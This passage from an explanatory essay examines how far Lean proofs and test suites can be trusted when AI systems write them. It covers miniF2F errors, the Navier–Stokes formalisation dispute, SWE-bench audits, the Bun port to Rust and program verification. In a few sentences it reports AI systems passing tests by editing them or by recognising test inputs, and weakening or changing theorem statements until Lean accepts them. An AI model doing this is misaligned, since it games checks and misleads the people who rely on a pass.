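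These errors had distorted the reported results. Ospanov and colleagues built systems that both translated miniF2F problems into Lean and proved them, then compared each proved theorem with the original English problem. The best system solved about 36%, compared with the roughly two thirds one might expect from the best published scores of 97% for translation and 69% for proof. Many of the Lean statements in miniF2F were simplified, so the provers had been tested on easier problems. On the corrected set, the best combination of translator and prover reached 70%.

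Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of their five sets, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. The computer could certify a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions, for 398 of these. The figures don't give an error rate, because many of the versions contain some of the same problems and many of the other warnings may be false alarms.

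Formal Conjectures is a better guide to what careful people achieve. It has 7,559 statements, and people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Contributors have still had to fix 291 unfaithful statements. At least 83% of those errors were made in translating original text that was accurate and explicit. An audit of 100 statements found 14 unfaithful ones, and the paper treats this as a minimum. Seven of the 14 had changed slightly but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were too weak. So for about 3 in 100 statements, a valid proof could have misled somebody about what it proved. The audit included 43 tests or basic facts about definitions, so the rate for research problems alone may differ.

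### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof showing that the speed of such a fluid can grow without limit in a finite time. Two disputes followed, one about the theorem and one about the paper.

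The Clay problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any of them counts as a solution. A and B say that the fluid's motion stays smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. C and D say that the motion can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D, and its proof applies a force to the fluid.

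The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* calls this force the crux and treats OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company doubts whether its result qualifies. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians are still debating whether the proof answers the original question.

The theorem fits the wording of the Clay problem, since Statement C explicitly allows a force. OpenAI didn't write the formal statement for the occasion. *Formal Conjectures* says the statement is the collection's own, with changes only to things like notation and imports. The decision not to claim the prize is weak evidence against the match, since a company in a public row over credit might have had other reasons.

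But C and A can both be true, because A is about a fluid with no force on it. OpenAI's proof doesn't show whether such a fluid can break down. People who always took that to be the real question can reasonably say it is still open. They disagree with OpenAI about which question matters, and examining the Lean code won't settle that.

The other dispute began on 6 October, when Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge published "Navier-Stokes lost in translation". It compares the reasoning in the Lean code with that in OpenAI's paper and finds that the two differ.

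Their clearest example is Lemma 8.6. It concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square with opposite edges joined. N⁻¹F is the function whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. Write ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size reached by F and its derivatives up to order m. The paper says

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

and the closest result in Lean amounts to

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K don't depend on F. The Lean result is weaker, because it requires control of one more derivative of F.

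The paper may still be correct. Its argument reduces to summing terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³ over all points k of a two-dimensional grid, and such a sum is finite whenever the exponent is greater than 2. The paper's four extra derivatives therefore look sufficient, and the Lean proof seems to have used one more than it needed. Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the paper is correct.

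Their other example is a bound on an effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on the local size of the difference between two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses a different argument. Neither bound can easily replace the other.

Such mismatches arise naturally from how AI systems formalise proofs. The system writes some Lean, runs the checker and revises until the proof passes. The checker does not compare the proof with the paper, so the system can depart from the paper's argument whenever that helps. Bastounis and colleagues show this with the simple inequality x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" with the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the proof in Lean. ChatGPT used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the valid proof it returned did not confirm the original argument.

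Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check is a reason to accept the theorem, but not the paper. Anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 as the paper states it can't rely on the Lean code, which proves only the weaker version.

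### Ways to check the meaning

A person can start by asking for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, with a Lean proof that it does. No such example exists for the theorem about a prime equal to 4. This check catches contradictory assumptions but not a conclusion that is too weak.

Another method that takes little effort is to run an automatic prover on the statement. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on the whole collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, they mostly find errors in the statements. A surprisingly short proof of a famous open problem suggests that the formal statement is wrong, as does a disproof of a widely believed conjecture. The method is less useful when a statement is only slightly wrong and still hard to prove or disprove.

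A theorem also depends on the definitions it uses. Jason Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, a discussion among Lean users, suggests tracing these back to definitions on which people have already built many theorems. A wrong definition of a prime number, for example, would have caused problems throughout Mathlib. Heavy use of the underlying definitions is much of the reason for trusting Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sometimes this tracing is short. When an AI system called Gauss proved a strong form of the prime number theorem in 2025, the statement used only one definition from outside Mathlib. But even a heavily used definition can follow a convention that readers don't expect. Thousands of theorems rely on Mathlib's division, which sets 1/0 equal to 0.

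New definitions need their own tests, and the Liquid Tensor Experiment is the best-known example. The mathematician Peter Scholze wanted a computer to check a difficult theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen, and a team of volunteers finished the check in Lean in 2022. The theorem says that certain objects called Ext groups are zero. If the team had mistakenly defined Ext groups so that they were always zero, the theorem would have been trivial but would still have passed every check Lean can make.

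Rute says the team dealt with this kind of risk by proving extra theorems, much like unit tests in programming, that together fix the meaning of each definition. For example, any two complete ordered fields are essentially the same. If somebody constructs a number system in Lean in some obscure way and then proves that it is a complete ordered field, it must be the real numbers, and a reader can ignore the construction. For Ext groups, a useful test would be to calculate one known to be nonzero, such as Ext¹(ℤ/2, ℤ), and check that it comes out right, which would rule out a definition that made them all zero.

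Rute points out that an AI system can prove such tests. Somebody still has to choose them, which requires knowing what properties the object should have, and read their statements, which are usually easier to understand than the definition. A definition can still be wrong in a case that nobody thought to test. Formal Conjectures contains 2,144 statements that serve as tests and 608 that give basic properties of definitions, together over a third of the collection.

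Two people can also formalise the same claim separately and then try to prove that their versions are equivalent. If one of them forgot an assumption or overlooked a division by zero, the proof will probably fail and show where the versions differ. This method won't reveal an error that both made, and two AI systems with similar training may well make the same errors. It also can't fix an unclear source. Attempts to formalise another Erdős question, Problem 978, showed that the original wording lacked several necessary conditions, so two people could have produced equivalent versions that both missed what Erdős meant.

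Translating the Lean back into English is the most attractive method for people who can't read Lean. An AI system can do it in seconds, and the reader then compares two paragraphs of English. But the translation can hide the error. "There is a number x with 1/x = 0" is a natural translation of the bad theorem above, yet it leaves out the convention that makes the theorem true. Asking for a translation that spells out every convention, default value and edge case is safer. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody must then check that this second translation is faithful too.

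Expert reading remains the most trusted method. Rute's procedure reduces the work by putting the main theorem and the definitions it needs into separate template files, so the expert can ignore the rest. These files do the same job as comparator's challenge file. Experts still miss mistakes, as the audit of Formal Conjectures shows.

### How often AI translations are faithful

Whether a formal theorem is judged to say what was meant depends a great deal on who is judging. Ospanov and colleagues tested two AI translators, Herald and Kimina, on miniF2F. An AI judge translated each Lean statement back into English and decided whether it matched the original, and human experts also judged the translations. The translators had 128 attempts at each problem in some runs and one in others.

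| Translator | Version of the problems | Attempts | Faithful, according to AI | Faithful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | original | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | original | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Kimina | corrected, competition wording | 128 | 98.4% | 75.4% |
| Herald | original | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Kimina | original | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |

The AI judge counted too few problems as successes when each had one attempt and far too many when each had 128, probably because it often rejects good translations and often accepts bad ones. With 128 attempts, a problem counts as a success if the judge accepts any of them, so a bad translation has many chances to get through. The same effect should be expected whenever one AI system keeps trying until another accepts its work.

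These translators date from 2025, and newer systems are probably better at competition problems, but textbooks are harder. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified definitions and theorems. The project relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined some of the results. Meta reported that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but one of these users, Jack McCarthy, couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. These are critics' comments on individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project.

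The risk of mistranslation also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses conjectures about integer sequences, which an AI agent translated into Lean. It argues that the risk is relatively low for such conjectures because they mostly need only integers and simple operations on them, without long chains of definitions.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that a subtle error in a formal statement can let someone prove a claim on a technicality, and that the risk is greater when an AI system writes the statement. If the same system also writes the proof, it may keep changing the statement until it reaches a version it can prove.

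Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system could translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Their proof uses the earlier example of a textbook that defines a number as the smallest n for which an equation has no solution. No program can decide for every such equation whether the number exists, even with a machine that could tell whether any given program will stop. But a translator that must either translate faithfully or refuse would sometimes have to decide whether such a number exists.

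The theorem is correct, but it matters little in everyday use. It rules out a translator that always gives an answer and is never wrong. It would rule out a human one too, if people can't solve problems that no computer can. A translator could also add "if such a number exists" to the statement, or stop and ask the author. The errors in miniF2F came from missing brackets, dropped conditions and wrong functions, all of which can be found.

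### When AI systems write the definitions

In November 2026 the startup Axiom announced that its AI agents had formalised the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong began in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of Lean, roughly 2,000 per page.

The Stacks formalisation is similar in size to Anthropic's Fermat proof, but it is much harder to check that it says what was meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is one short statement, whereas people will use the Stacks formalisation for its definitions and thousands of separate theorems. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom told Mehta that researchers who wanted to check new work in algebraic geometry had little to build on in Lean before this. If they now build on a wrong definition, their own theorems will be wrong in the same way, and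 Lean will still accept them.

The size of the project provides some protection. Results in the Stacks Project depend heavily on each other, so a bad definition in an early chapter ought to make some later theorem impossible to prove. But this check works only if the agents keep the later theorems as the book states them. An agent that can't prove a theorem may correct the faulty definition, or it may weaken the theorem, and Lean will accept either. A definition that is too easy to satisfy may even make later proofs shorter.

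Mehta's article gives the company's account and mentions no outside check of the definitions. An in-house Lean expert at first taught the agents what good work looks like, and Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, says the agents later picked this up on their own. That may well be true of style, but it isn't evidence that the definitions are faithful.

Outside experts could check a random sample. If they compared 100 theorems and definitions with the book and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 3%. In a library of 45,000 items, the size of Meta's, a 3% error rate would still mean 1,350 errors, and the experts wouldn't know where they were. An error in a basic definition would matter far more than one in a final theorem, so it makes sense to check the most heavily used definitions first and to prove test theorems about each.

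Someone who needs only one theorem from the Stacks formalisation has less to check. They can trace the definitions its statement depends on and ask an algebraic geometer who reads Lean to review them. In algebraic geometry the chain of definitions can be long, and few people know both the subject and Lean.

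## Accepting AI-written code because it passes tests

Far more people can read a software test than can review a Lean definition in algebraic geometry. Test suites are also the usual machine check on AI-written code, since most serious software projects already have one. If every test passes, someone who can't read the program has a reason to accept it. The strength of that reason depends mostly on where the expected results came from and how the AI system got the code to pass.

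### Where the expected results come from

Suppose a shop delivers free on orders of $50 or more and charges $5 on smaller ones. One test runs the program on a $20 order and passes if the answer is $5. The test oracle is just the comparison of the program's answer with $5, and anyone who works in the shop could have supplied that figure.

Other expected results take specialist knowledge. Browsers have to display web pages that contain mistakes, so the HTML standard sets out what a parser (the program that turns a page's text into a tree of nested elements) must build from faulty text. For example, `<b><p></b></i>` opens bold text, opens a paragraph, closes the bold inside the paragraph and then closes italics that nobody opened. Most people who write web pages don't know the correct tree for this.

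The example comes from Stenström's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* (2025), a developer's account of having AI agents write a complete HTML parser. The agents worked until the parser passed all of html5lib-tests, a public suite with thousands of cases like this one. Stenström thought he knew HTML when he started, and he writes that he still doesn't know it properly. Other people had written the tests' expected results, which contained the knowledge he lacked.

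Developers can also take expected results from a program they already trust or from an earlier version of the one being tested. This produces thousands of results with very little effort, but the new program must then repeat any mistakes in those results to pass. An AI system can write the expected results too, but if it also wrote the code, the tests lack the independent origin that De Millo and colleagues asked for.

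### The arithmetic of a pass

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs that people actually give it. A test on one input, drawn at random from that use, passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n passes would happen less than 5% of the time. So after n passes and no failures, a person can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

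If code passes 300 tests drawn at random from the cases it will handle, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%. A shop that takes 10,000 orders a day could use code that passed all 3,000 tests and still get ten delivery charges wrong daily. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would require 3 million tests.

The bound assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, and they seldom are. Suppose 2% of the shop's orders involve a gift card and the program gets all of them wrong. If the author wrote 300 tests and didn't think of gift cards, all 300 can pass, and the bound of 1% is false. Another 3,000 tests of the same kind would make the bound much lower, but it would still be false. Good testers often pick awkward cases on purpose. That finds more bugs, but it doesn't give a bound either, because nobody knows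 how often those cases come up in real use.

The bound also holds only if nobody fitted the code to the tests. A program that stores the answers to 300 tests and returns nonsense for everything else will pass them all. Trying many versions of a program can also fit the code to the tests, even if none of them stores the answers. If an agent writes 1,000 versions, each of which fails on a different random 2% of inputs, and keeps the first to pass the same 300 tests, each version has about one chance in 430 of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 90%. The version the agent keeps still fails 2% of the time, twice what the bound allows. The AI judge of Lean translations was fooled in much the same way when the translators had 128 attempts.

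Real agents look at the failing test and repair the code rather than writing versions at random. But an agent that keeps repairing until every test passes will reach that point whatever the code's failure rate on other inputs, so the passing tests are poor evidence about those inputs. AI systems also sometimes pass the tests without doing the task, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises the test inputs.

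The usual remedy is to withhold some tests from the agent. If a person draws these tests from real use and runs them only once, at the end, the 3/n arithmetic is valid again. If the code fails and the agent learns why, the person needs new tests.

### Ways to judge a suite

A person who inherits a suite will want to know how good it is. The easiest measure is coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Here is the shop's rule as a program:

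```
def delivery(total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Two tests, with orders of $20 and $80, run every line, so coverage is 100%, but neither checks an order of exactly $50. High coverage therefore proves very little about whether the code is correct, although low coverage is a reliable sign that it is poorly tested.

Mutation testing is stricter. A tool makes a small change to the program, reruns the tests, undoes the change and tries another. The suite catches a change if at least one test fails. The table shows six changes to the delivery program.

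| Change | Tests at $20 and $80 | Adding a test at $50 | Adding a test at $49 too |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>= 50` becomes `< 50` | caught | caught | caught |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | caught | caught | caught |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | caught | caught | caught |
| `>= 50` becomes `> 50` | missed | caught | caught |
| `>= 50` becomes `>= 60` | missed | caught | caught |
| `>= 50` becomes `>= 40` | missed | missed | caught |
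| Score | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A non-programmer can use this result, because each missed change points to a case that nobody tested. But they can't learn from it what the program should do in that case. If the shopkeeper meant free delivery on orders *over* $50, the program and the expected result in the $50 test are both wrong, yet the suite still scores six out of six.

In property-based testing, a developer states a property that should hold for all inputs, and a tool generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks it. The developer doesn't have to write an expected result for each input. For the shop, the charge should never be negative and should never rise as the order gets bigger. A program that charges everybody $5 would pass both checks, so property-based tests work best alongside some ordinary tests.

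Stenström measured test coverage and found that no test reached large parts of his parser. He reasoned that the suite covered everything important, so he had the agent delete those parts, which cut one component from 786 lines to 453. Worried that he had removed too much, he then asked the agent for a program that generates broken HTML. Its output crashed the parser, even though the parser had passed the whole suite. After repairs, the parser processed 3 million generated pages without crashing.

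If nobody changed the code during that run, the 3/n rule puts the crash rate below one in a million for pages like those the generator makes, though real pages may differ. The run also tested only for crashes, which can be detected without any knowledge of HTML, and a parser can build the wrong tree for every page without crashing.

### Tests that reject right answers

Tests can reject correct code, which wastes time and may lead someone to throw away a good program. They can also accept incorrect code, which is worse for someone relying on a pass and harder to notice because nothing fails.

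In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues made an early measurement of the second kind of error with EvalPlus. They took HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems that developers used to compare AI models, and increased the number of tests about eightyfold. They corrected mistakes in some of the reference solutions, then ran the solutions to get the expected results. GPT-4's score fell from 88% to 76%. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed on inputs those tests left out.

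Later benchmarks took their tests from real software projects. SWE-bench, also from 2023, gives a model a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a change without seeing the tests. A grader then runs tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, as well as tests that passed both before and after the fix and should still pass. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

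Many of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified still had bad tests, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers examining each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests depended on details of one particular solution. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and another 5.1% had assorted faults.

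One problem, from a tool called Pylint, requires type information to appear in a diagram. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human programmer chose and that isn't in the description. A correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another problem, from the algebra library SymPy, the human fix dealt with three reported issues at once, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

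OpenAI chose problems on which a model kept failing, so the 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16%. Even that is higher than the 5% to 10% estimated earlier by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch based its estimate partly on the fact that the projects' maintainers had merged the original fixes. Merging is good evidence that a fix was right, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept a different correct fix.

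OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled it from the project's release notes. When a model passes by remembering the fix, the result is little evidence of how it would do on a new problem.

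OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation a few months later. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two groups reviewed them. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. A separate audit of the full set, in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable.

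Some SWE-bench Pro tasks had the more dangerous kind of fault, tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. Engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The true share may well be higher. Finding wrong answers that pass the tests requires starting with solutions that passed, but OpenAI chose the SWE-bench Verified problems because a model failed them. That method works well for finding tests that reject correct answers, but poorly for finding tests that accept wrong ones. The filter for SWE-bench Pro also relied partly on records of failures.

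### Whether maintainers would merge the code

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a study by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR paid four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

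The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the maximum achievable rate and scaled the models' acceptance rates to it, so 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would still not have been merged. Including changes that failed the tests, the models' adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

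Some of the rejections were for code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't fit the project, which tests of behaviour can't detect. A person who only wants to run the program may not care, at least until somebody has to change it. But the maintainers also rejected changes that had passed the tests even though they broke other parts of the project or didn't fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing changes from it that didn't work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

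The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, to see whether the tests had rejected good code. They would have accepted a failed change for only one of the 27 problems. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests were fair. METR asked whether a maintainer would accept the change, and a change that fails an unfair test can also be bad for other reasons.

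The models in METR's study are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Each had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the problems and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. Expert review is also noisy, since these maintainers approved only 68% of the code that their own projects had already accepted.

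### Projects that relied on strong suites

Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude working at once translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product.

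Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, and exercise the program from outside, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows AI coding closely, calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite because the tests could serve as a conformance suite. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once everything passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

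The 60,624 tests were not a random sample of real use, and the agents had worked on the code until it passed them, so the 3/n rule can't be used to put the failure rate below one in 20,000. By July, users and developers had found 19 things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all since fixed.

One of these bugs involved a line of code that both checked a condition and updated a list that page reloading depended on. Zig always runs such a line. The Rust version used a kind of check that is removed from release builds, so the update was removed too, although it still worked in the developers' debug builds. In another, a placeholder that the agents had left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects hit that limit, but evidently none of the tests did.

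The test suite also rejected correct behavior. One test gave Bun a file nested 25,000 levels deep and passed only if Bun returned an error, because the old version ran out of the memory available for reading it. The Rust version used less memory, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Someone had to understand the reason for the failure to recognize that the new behavior was an improvement.

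Nineteen known faults in a program of that size is a good result, but the tests weren't the only safeguard. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change for bugs. Sumner, who had started Bun and written its first version alone, read a lot of the code with the Zig and the Rust side by side. After the merge, the code went through eleven rounds of security review. The port is strong evidence that a good test suite can save an expert from reading a million lines of code, but weaker evidence that someone who can't read the code could rely on one.

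Stenström's parser is closer to that situation. He reviewed the agent's code as it came in, but he didn't understand all of its algorithms. At one stage the project included 690 lines of Rust, a language he doesn't know, and he accepted them because they passed the tests. The finished parser is about 3,000 lines of Python. None of the other parsers he tried passed 90% of the test suite, and html5lib, the project the tests came from, passed 88%.

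Others then reused the tests. Willison needed four and a half hours and a handful of prompts to get a JavaScript version that passes 9,200 of them (Willison 2025, *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*). Versions in OCaml and Swift followed within days (Willison 2025, *swift-justhtml*).

A C compiler written by Claude shows more of the limits of relying on tests. A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. He spent most of his own effort on the tests and the surrounding set-up. He thinks the tests have to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem."

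The hardest target was the Linux kernel, because one bad file among thousands can stop it from working. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, as the oracle, so no person had to know the correct machine instructions for any file. His test program compiled a random selection of files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, the test program switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again until it had narrowed down the fault.

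The finished compiler can build Linux and passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own "torture tests". It can't build every project, and it still relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Chris Lattner, who has spent much of his career on compilers, reviewed it in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). According to the blog gu-log (2026), he found that the compiler doesn't read the real system header files, which tell a program what the operating system provides. Instead, it has whatever the tests need built in, and he took this as a sign that it won't work well far beyond them. Carlini's list of large programs it compiles is some evidence against this, but the agents had worked directly on several of them, including SQLite and Redis, so those were in effect part of the tests.

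### Who wrote the suites

In all three projects, experts had built the tests before the AI system started. Sumner wrote Bun's first line of Zig in April 2021, so its developers had up to five years to build its test suite. GCC first appeared in 1987, and its developers have been adding tests ever since.

The HTML tests have the best-documented history. In December 2006, James Graham was writing a parser from the draft HTML standard. His one complaint was that there were no test cases, which he raised in *Test cases for parsing spec*, a thread on the mailing list of WHATWG, the group that maintains the standard. A reply proposed tests that would work with any parser and include the expected results. Days later, the standard's editor added about a hundred tests from Google, according to *html5lib patch to use unittest* (Hickson, 2006).

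Work on the tests and the standard then improved both. van Kesteren (2010), who started html5lib with Graham, recalls that the standard, the tests, their parser and Firefox's new parser all developed together, with changes to each leading to changes in the others. The Go programming language project keeps a copy of the tests, with a copyright notice that covers 2006 to 2013 and lists Graham, Geoffrey Sneddon and other contributors. Stenström could use all of this work for free.

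These suites have another advantage over the SWE-bench tests. They are meant to describe what any correct program should do, or at least they run from outside the program. Most SWE-bench tests began as a check on one programmer's fix, which is how a private name like `get_annotation` became a requirement. Before accepting code because it passes a suite, a person can ask whether a program written by somebody else could pass the same tests. If other parsers or compilers already run them, the answer is mostly yes.

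Most new software has no such suite. A company that wants a program for its own pay rules can't download tests for it, and the AI system that writes the program will usually offer to write them as well. The AI can be very useful for choosing inputs, running the mutation tool and pointing out cases that nobody has considered. But someone who knows the rules should supply the expected results, or at least check each one. For the delivery charge, that is the shopkeeper, who can say what a $50 order should cost without reading any code. For overtime on a public holiday that falls during someone's parental leave, it's a payroll specialist, who may have hundreds of such cases to settle.

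## Accepting code because it is proved correct

A payroll specialist can work out the correct results for hundreds of test cases by hand, and almost every combination of hours, rates and leave will still be untested. With a program verifier or a proof assistant, the specialist would state each rule once, and the tool would check the program against it for every input the rule covers. The specialist would have far less to write, but would have to get each rule exactly right.

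### How a proof about a program works

Sorting a list of numbers is a small enough task to show every step. Here is one simple method, in a mixture of Python and English:

```
def sort(a):
    r = a copy of a
    for i in range(len(r)):
        find the smallest item at position i or later
        swap it with the item at position i
    return r
```

Positions start at 0. For [3, 1, 2], the first round swaps the 3 and the 1, the second swaps the 3 and the 2, and the third changes nothing.

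The precondition is that every item is an ordinary number. This excludes "not a number", a special value that many programming languages use for results such as 0/0. That value is neither smaller nor larger than any other, so a list that contains it has no proper order. The postcondition is that each item in the result is no larger than the one after it.

The loop is the hard part to verify because it can run any number of times, so nobody can check every round separately. The author therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and remains true after every round. For this program, the invariant is that after i rounds the first i items are in order and none is larger than any item after them.

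From the program, the specification and the invariant, the verifier works out a list of proof obligations, which are separate logical claims that together make the program correct:

1. The invariant holds before the first round. It does, because there are no "first 0 items" to be out of order.
2. If the invariant holds after i rounds, it still holds after one more. The next round brings forward the smallest remaining item, which is at least as large as everything before it and no larger than anything after it.
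3. Once the loop has dealt with every position, the invariant implies the postcondition.
4. The loop ends. This one stops after as many rounds as the list has items.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In both, a solver tries to prove each obligation automatically. In Lean, a person or an AI system writes the proofs, with some help from automatic tactics, and the kernel checks them.

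A failed obligation doesn't always mean that the program is wrong. Suppose the author forgets the second half of the invariant and says only that the first i items are in order. The solver can then return the list [5, 1, 2] after one round as a counterexample. The 5 on its own is in order, but the next round leaves the 1 where it is, so the first two items are out of order. The real program never reaches that state, because its first round would have moved the 1 to the front. The shorter invariant is true but too weak to rule the state out. Much of the skill in program verification has traditionally been in finding invariants that are strong enough.

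Someone who only has to accept or reject the program can ignore the invariant, because a proof obligation will fail if the invariant is wrong. They need to read the precondition and postcondition and make sure that nobody has switched off the check. In Dafny and Verus, `assume` makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Everything after `assume(false)` passes, so `assume` deserves the same suspicion as `sorry` in Lean.

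### What the sorting specification leaves out

The postcondition above requires only that the result be ordered. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, since an empty list has no two items out of order. Requiring the result to have the same length as the input, and to contain only items from the input, is still not enough, because [1, 1, 1] would pass as the sorted version of [3, 1, 2]. The result has to be a rearrangement of the input, with each value occurring exactly as many times as it does in the input.

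For plain numbers, these two conditions leave exactly one correct answer. But if a shop sorts its orders by price and two orders cost $20, either can come first. If the shop wants the order placed earlier to come first, it has to add that as a third condition.

The specification also leaves out speed. A program that tries rearrangements one by one until it finds an ordered one would pass, although 20 different items have about 2.4 billion billion rearrangements. The specification doesn't limit memory either, and it leaves open whether the program may alter the original list. In some verifiers, a proof shows only that any result the program returns is right, not that the program finishes.

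How long code takes to run can affect its security. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a library for secure internet connections whose code takes a different path depending on the secret key. Every answer is correct, but an attacker who times the answers can learn something about the key. A proof rules this out only if the specification covers timing.

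Another way to specify a program is to write a simple, slow version and require the fast one to give the same results. In a talk, de Moura shows three lines he wrote that apply a function to every item in a tree. He asked an AI system for a version that handles deep trees better, with a proof that the results are identical, and it wrote 70 lines. The slow version determines every detail of the result, including any the author didn't think about. If the shop used the sorting method above as its specification, orders of $20, $20 and $10 would come out with the two $20 orders the wrong way round, because the first round swaps the first order with the last.

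### How well AI systems write verified code

Verified code requires a specification, a program and a proof, and benchmarks differ in how much of this the AI system has to write.

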